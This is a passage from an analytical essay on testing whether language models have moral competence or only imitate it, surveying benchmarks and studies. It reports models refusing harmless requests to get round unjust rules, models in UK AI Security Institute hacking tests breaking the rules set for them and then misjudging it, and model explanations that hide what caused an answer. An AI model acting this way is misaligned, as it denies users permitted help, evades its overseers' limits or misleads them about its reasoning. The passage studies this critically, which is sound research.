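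Contemplatives reasonably reply that someone who has trained can recognise insight in another person, just as a mathematician can recognise a good proof that would mean nothing to most people. Zen schools have a formal procedure for this, in which a teacher questions the student in private, often for years, rejects answers that are merely clever, and eventually certifies those who have reached the insight themselves. Outsiders can take up the training and find out whether they come to see the same thing.

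People can recognise some things without being able to explain how, and it would be unfair to demand a definition before accepting such a skill. But we usually trust these skills because something else confirms them. A wine taster can identify bottles with the labels covered, and computers can now check a mathematician's proof. The scholar Robert Sharf pointed out in 1995 that Buddhist teachers, even within a single school, often disagree about which experiences count as which stage of the path. Sasaki also had the authority to judge whether others had seen the truth.

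Researchers could run a blind test by collecting answers to Zen questions from certified masters, from scholars who have never meditated and from language models, then asking other masters to pick out the ones that came from insight. If the masters could not, they might say that a teacher judges insight by how a student sits, pours tea and treats the cook, not by written answers. That would be a sensible reply, and most of what it mentions is conduct, which people without special insight can also observe.

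## Telling moral competence from a good imitation

People can observe a language model's conduct too, since anyone can read its answers and developers can record what it does as an agent. But the same good answer to the daughter's letter could come from recognising what matters to her and her mother, or from reproducing what people usually say in reply to such letters.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them "based on morally relevant considerations". A pupil who has memorised last year's exam answers can repeat them without understanding the subject, and will probably fail this year's exam.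 Similarly, a model's good answers to known questions would be a poor basis for letting it decide who gets an organ transplant, an example from the University of Alabama at Birmingham's *UAB Reporter* (2026).

This definition does not require a model to care about anyone. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), if competence also needs motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Haas and colleagues require the right considerations to produce the answer, which is easier to test.

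### The facsimile problem

It is hard to tell whether a model's answer results from moral reasoning or only imitates reasoning in its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. The problem is worst for well-known dilemmas, because the training text probably contains both the dilemmas and what experts have written about them.

One remedy is to invent a case that resembles a familiar one but differs in what matters. Haas and colleagues describe a sperm donation within a family that would make one man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. This sounds like incest, but nobody has sex with a relative, and the child's genetic parents need not be related. A model that relies on the resemblance may still condemn the donation for the usual reasons against incest. A competent model would check whether there are other reasons against it, such as its effect on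 the family.

Another way to tell competence from imitation is to change one fact in a case at a time. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning his surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no moral difference. Researchers can make many changes of both kinds, relevant and irrelevant, and see which ones alter the AI's verdict.

| What the model is doing | A relevant fact changes | An irrelevant fact changes |
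|---|---|---|
| Using the right considerations | Verdict often changes | Verdict rarely changes |
| Repeating a stock verdict | Verdict rarely changes | Verdict rarely changes |
| Reacting to the wording | Verdict often changes | Verdict often changes |

Researchers need both columns. If they changed only the day of the week, a model that condemned every lie would look admirably steady.

Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to make an imitator fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. They also suggest arguing with the model, because it may abandon an appropriate answer when the user objects, or reach one only after the user has supplied the evidence. Appropriate answers also vary between cultures, which makes testing harder. Haas and colleagues suggest that it may take a global effort to develop tests suited to particular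 cultures, and don't think a clever test can solve the problem.

The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. He mainly objects that people already talk of AI's "moral expertise" when nobody has a test for it.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding suggests what such tests should cover. She distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. If a reliable friend tells you that eating meat is wrong, you might come to know it but still be unable to explain why, or to say whether eating oysters is wrong too. Hills thinks understanding why requires a set of related abilities.

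A landlord acts wrongly if he keeps a tenant's deposit to pay for a sink that was already cracked when she moved in.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Offer an explanation with one bad step and ask which step fails |
| Explain the verdict in your own words | Ask why the landlord was wrong, and compare the answer with experts' reasons |
| Reach the verdict from the reason | Say that the crack was there first, and ask what he should do |
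| Do the same in a similar case | Make the tenant responsible for the crack, or have a school charge a pupil for a book that was already torn |
| Find the reason when given the verdict | Say only that he acted wrongly, and ask which document in the tenancy file shows why |
| Do the same in a similar case | Use another file, in which a different document is decisive |

People have these abilities to different degrees, so understanding is also a matter of degree. A model could show all of them in text, and none of them requires feeling. For Hills, these abilities are most of what understanding is. A critic may object that they are only signs of understanding, but would then have to say what more is needed and what it would add.

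Most tests have covered little of this list. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that these mainly checked whether a model's verdict matched people's. Delphi's 92.8% was a score of this kind. Kilov and colleagues would also test whether a model recognises when it doesn't yet know enough to judge, an ability that Hills's list leaves out.

### Marking the reasons

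The most ambitious test of explanations is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025). For this test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, some about everyday life and some about choices that an AI agent might face. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 to 3, which is positive for something a good answer should include and negative for something it should avoid.

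In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that he cares, and the user asks whether to force herself to eat it. Suppose the criteria are recognising his effort (weight 3), considering that a polite lie may lead to more such meals (2), suggesting something kind and true to say (1), and telling her to mock his cooking (−2). An answer that does the first and third, and doesn't suggest mockery, scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 out of 8, or 75%.

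Most leading models have scored between 60% and 75% on their final answers. Chiu and colleagues also marked the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering. On average, it met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for weighing considerations against each other. Scores on mathematics and programming tests did not predict how well a model did.

A score of 70% means little unless we know how people would do. The philosophers wrote the criteria, which is a different task from answering the dilemmas. Chiu and colleagues did ask experts to write essays on 30 of the dilemmas, to check the marking. Good essays averaged 0.53, and good essays arguing for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55.

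It is unclear how these figures compare with the models' scores. If the scale starts at 0, as the description in the paper implies, the experts did worse than the models. But the paper's formula subtracts the weight of unsatisfied criteria, so its scale starts at −1. On that scale, the answer about the meal would score (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5, not 0.75, and the experts' averages would correspond to about 77%, slightly above the best model. The experts also wrote only about 500 words, and longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria.

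In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. For 100 dilemmas, three leading models wrote criteria that covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers' criteria covered. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify what a good analysis should contain, and that the original test had failed to elicit this ability.

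That conclusion is probably right, but the new test seems rather easy. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 86% on it, three points below Claude Opus 4.6, although its answers to the dilemmas scored only 54%. This suggests that listing nearly all the relevant considerations is easier than answering well. The daughter needs an adviser who can decide which considerations matter most in her case.

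Zhu and Lazar also compared the points that appeared in only one side's criteria. The models had more than twice as many of these as the philosophers, even on dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers. But most of the models' extra points concerned things like balanced framing, practical steps and admitting uncertainty. The counts were close for points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the philosophers. The philosophers more often added consequences specific to the case, such as damage to someone's career.

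Finally, Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it classified as too specific. The models' average score rose from 71% to 89%. Some of the original criteria demanded several things at once, such as a solution that was both "suitable and humane". But more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, and the original detail may sometimes have separated a thoughtful answer from a generic one. Models also did all the marking. Kilov and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, since a model can't reliably mark moral competence unless it has some moral competence itself.

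### Why people's approval is weak evidence

Ordinary readers rate models' moral advice highly, and in some studies they have preferred it to that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. This shows the advice is persuasive, but readers may like an answer because it is long, fluent or kind.

People who rate moral reasoning are influenced by who they think wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often struggled to tell a model's moral justifications from a person's. They agreed more with justifications they believed came from people, regardless of who had written them. If a belief about the author can change a rating, the rating partly measures something other than the quality of the reasoning. Even a perfect judge of quality would be measuring performance rather than competence, because a good imitation reads just as well as reasoning that comes from moral competence.

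### Answers that change with the wording

Rewording a question in ways that should not change the answer gives better evidence of imitation. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that models have a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often favour doing nothing. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was put. Such a model might answer no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so its advice would depend on which question the user asked.

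The bias towards "no" may be weaker evidence than it seems that nothing in the model was weighing the colleague's interests. Cheung and her colleagues also compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. Developers who reward a model for declining risky requests may teach it that "no" is a safe answer.

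Smaller changes can matter too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models changed their answers when the options' labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views don't hold up, because those studies had partly measured a preference for a label or position. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each question in several ways and averaging the answers, but that won't help the daughter, who will ask only once.

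Human judgement also depends on wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. 72% chose the first programme over a gamble when told it would certainly save 200 people, but 22% chose it when told that 400 people would certainly die. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' judgements about versions of the trolley problem also depended on the order in which they read them, even when the philosophers were experts on the subject and had time to reflect.

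Inconsistency alone can't show that a judge is only imitating, but the kind of inconsistency is more informative. "Saved" and "die" draw attention to different aspects of a real choice. A model that responds to a label such as "(A)", which describes no aspect of the choice, is making a mistake that people seldom make. An adviser with that fault needs fixing, whatever else it understands.

Other changes in context arguably should affect a verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help somebody, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They spelled out the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the user's family. Each change typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

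In a small survey of 132 people, the same changes had effects of a similar size but in a different order. People responded most to family ties (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11), then to stated benefits (8). For most of the models, stated benefits had the largest effect. Text-trained networks need not show this order, though a critic could reasonably see it as a sign of missing emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded most to suffering and family ties, and Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adding a direction to its internal vectors. It is also unclear which order is better, because a judge who breaks rules mainly for relatives may be more like a human but no wiser.

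### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, accuse models of imitation most directly. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through upholding law and social order (stage 4), to following universal principles (stage 6). They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can save his wife only by stealing a drug. Other models then sorted the more than 600 responses into the stages.

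About half of adults reason mostly at stage 4 and a fifth at stages 5 and 6, but 86% of the models' responses were at stages 5 and 6. Small models scored almost as high as large ones, and the average score hardly changed between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They think post-training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral judgement, without the development that produces such judgement in people.

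The comparison with human development is weak evidence, however. There is no reason to expect a network trained on adults' writing to pass through a child's stages. Reasoning at the same stage can also lead to different answers. Somebody who applied principles to every dilemma would always score at stage 5 or 6, even if she lied in one case and told the truth in the next. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages closely resemble the kind of answer that post-training rewards.

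Their other finding would be more serious if it held. Some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, and Kasat and colleagues take this to mean that the reasons and the choice came from separate processes. But Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices, and thought that someone at any stage might say that Heinz should steal or that he shouldn't. So it is doubtful that choices have stages that could conflict with the reasons. The mismatch was smallest in the largest models trained to reason at length, so even if it is real, training seems to affect it.

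The suspicion behind the study is still reasonable. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option (A). The models often chose (A) on new questions where it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. A model's explanation can therefore be fluent and have little to do with what caused its answer. The experiments on moral dumbfounding suggest that people also give explanations like this.

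### Whether the judgements fit together

A judge who responds to reasons should also be coherent across cases. Researchers can test this without agreeing on what is right, which is one attraction of the structural tests proposed in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). The most detailed study of this kind is *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), which uses seven versions of each statement, ranked from least to most worth choosing. MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, gives the example of a person's happiness, where the lowest-ranked version is a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes.

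Each version competes 20 times against each of 30 other statements. The share of wins against any one statement should never fall as we go up the ladder. Shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth share were 0.48, the whole ladder would fail against that statement, because the model would have chosen a better version less often than a worse one.

| Model | Ladders with no dip | Ladders with a reliable trend |
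|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Base (pretrained only) | 10% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 41% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning first | 80% | 58% |

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. So a model could contradict itself by preferring more happiness to less, the smaller amount to some third thing, and that third thing to the larger amount. If a person did this, we would doubt that their choices reflected a settled view.

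However, the gap between 10% and 80% exaggerates how much more coherent post-trained models are. Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained model by its exact probabilities, so any dip, however small, counted as a failure. Opus usually made the same choice every time, so its shares often stayed level, which counted as a pass. A model that always chose the first statement it had learned to prefer, whatever the rung, would score 100%. The last column of the table shows that the pretrained model responded to the rungs more often than Opus did.

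Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 points. It gave the models no new contact with the world, so some of their incoherence came from answering too quickly. Its benefit varied by subject. When Opus reasoned first, it scored 100% on statements about life and species but 47% on religion, where people's writing conflicts much more.

Nobody has given people the same test, but MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of earlier research, describes a related comparison. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each answered one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. Their abstract values accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their concrete judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people. The models were less coherent, but the human figures are not high either. People also have friends, colleagues and courts to point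 out when they contradict themselves.

### Judging one way and acting another

A model can judge correctly and still act badly. In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), users asked for help getting round a rule. In most cases the rule did not deserve obedience, because it was unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or because the user had a good case for an exception. In the control cases the rule was sound.

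Models helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of the control requests, so whether a rule deserved obedience did affect their responses, but not nearly enough. They still refused 59.6% of the requests where the information could not be misused. For example, if a hospice had a pointless rule against visitors after six, most models might refuse to help a son who arrived at seven get in.

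The differences between companies suggest an explanation for this other than a failure of moral perception. Lazar's article for the Cosmos Institute reports that OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was good or bad. xAI's Grok helped with nearly everything, including many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling good rules from bad ones. Lazar attributes the refusals by OpenAI's models to the company's written instructions, which he thinks make them too deferential to authority.

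Cheating is the opposite failure, in which a model breaks a rule it ought to follow. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of five leading models and set rules about what they were allowed to do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five broke the rules and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. The institute had not prompted any of them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a forbidden action and then carry it out.

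This is the clearest case of a moral verdict that fails to guide behavior. A motivational internalist might say that GPT-5.6 Sol did not really judge the action wrong. A more ordinary explanation is that developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. If a shortcut completes the task and nobody notices, training strengthens whatever led to the shortcut, even if the model has also learned to write that shortcuts are wrong.

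Following the rules would not by itself show competence either. A model that obeyed every rule without question would never cheat in the Institute's tests, but it would do very badly in *Blind Refusal*. To show that a model responds to what makes rules worth following, researchers would have to give the same model both tests and find that it followed the good rules and helped people get around the bad ones.

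### A missing ingredient or a fault in training

Models sometimes fail at moral judgement in opposite ways. If they failed because they lacked feeling, perception or wordless insight, we would expect their failures to be similar, since they all lack the same thing. When users wanted to get round a rule, OpenAI's models tended to refuse whether the rule was good or bad, while Grok tended to help either way. Verdicts can also differ widely. MINT Lab's review describes a study of more than 10,000 quarrels posted on Reddit, in which Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 87%. These models work in much the same way, so the differences probably come mostly from how their developers trained them.

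This argument shows that training affects how often models fail, but not that training could remove every failure. Pupils' marks depend heavily on their teachers, yet there may still be something that no pupil can learn from a book. Models might likewise lack something that limits even the best of them. Nobody knows whether there is such a limit on how well a model can judge unfiltered cases from real life.

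Some of the failures also fit the critic's explanation better than others. A person who had never felt anything could still notice that "(A)" is not a reason, and that saying "no" to both versions of a question is illogical. The critic's explanation is a better fit for the weaker response to vivid suffering and family ties, and for the tendency to leave out consequences specific to a case. Researchers could look for a missing ingredient there by checking whether these failures remain after training aimed at correcting them.

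### Whether any test could settle it

A sceptic can object that a perfect imitation would pass every test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such an imitation, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would converse as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies, and hardly anyone thinks it would understand the conversation.

No language model can store an answer to every possible letter. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, letters of 50 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model has perhaps a few trillion weights, so if it answers new letters well, it must be using patterns that apply to many cases.

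The sceptic can accept this but reply that the patterns may be the wrong ones. For example, a model might track what writers tend to condemn, and so agree with a competent judge except about cruelties that writers have ignored. Testing the model on such cases can expose the difference, and the more of them it gets right, the less plausible the sceptic's explanation becomes. Researchers can also look inside the model, which is hard to do with a person. If they suppressed its representation of the mother's fear and its advice stayed the same, they would have evidence that the fear had not influenced the advice, even if the answer mentioned it often. Kasat and colleagues agree that behaviour alone cannot establish their hypothesis, and that confirming it would take this kind of evidence.

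Some sceptics would not accept that evidence either. They would say that a model which noticed the mother's fear, gave it the right weight and changed its advice because of it would still be imitating, since it felt nothing. Their position is coherent, and no test of judgement could refute it. But such a sceptic can no longer predict that the daughter will get worse advice from the model than from the chaplain, because a test could show whether the advice was worse.
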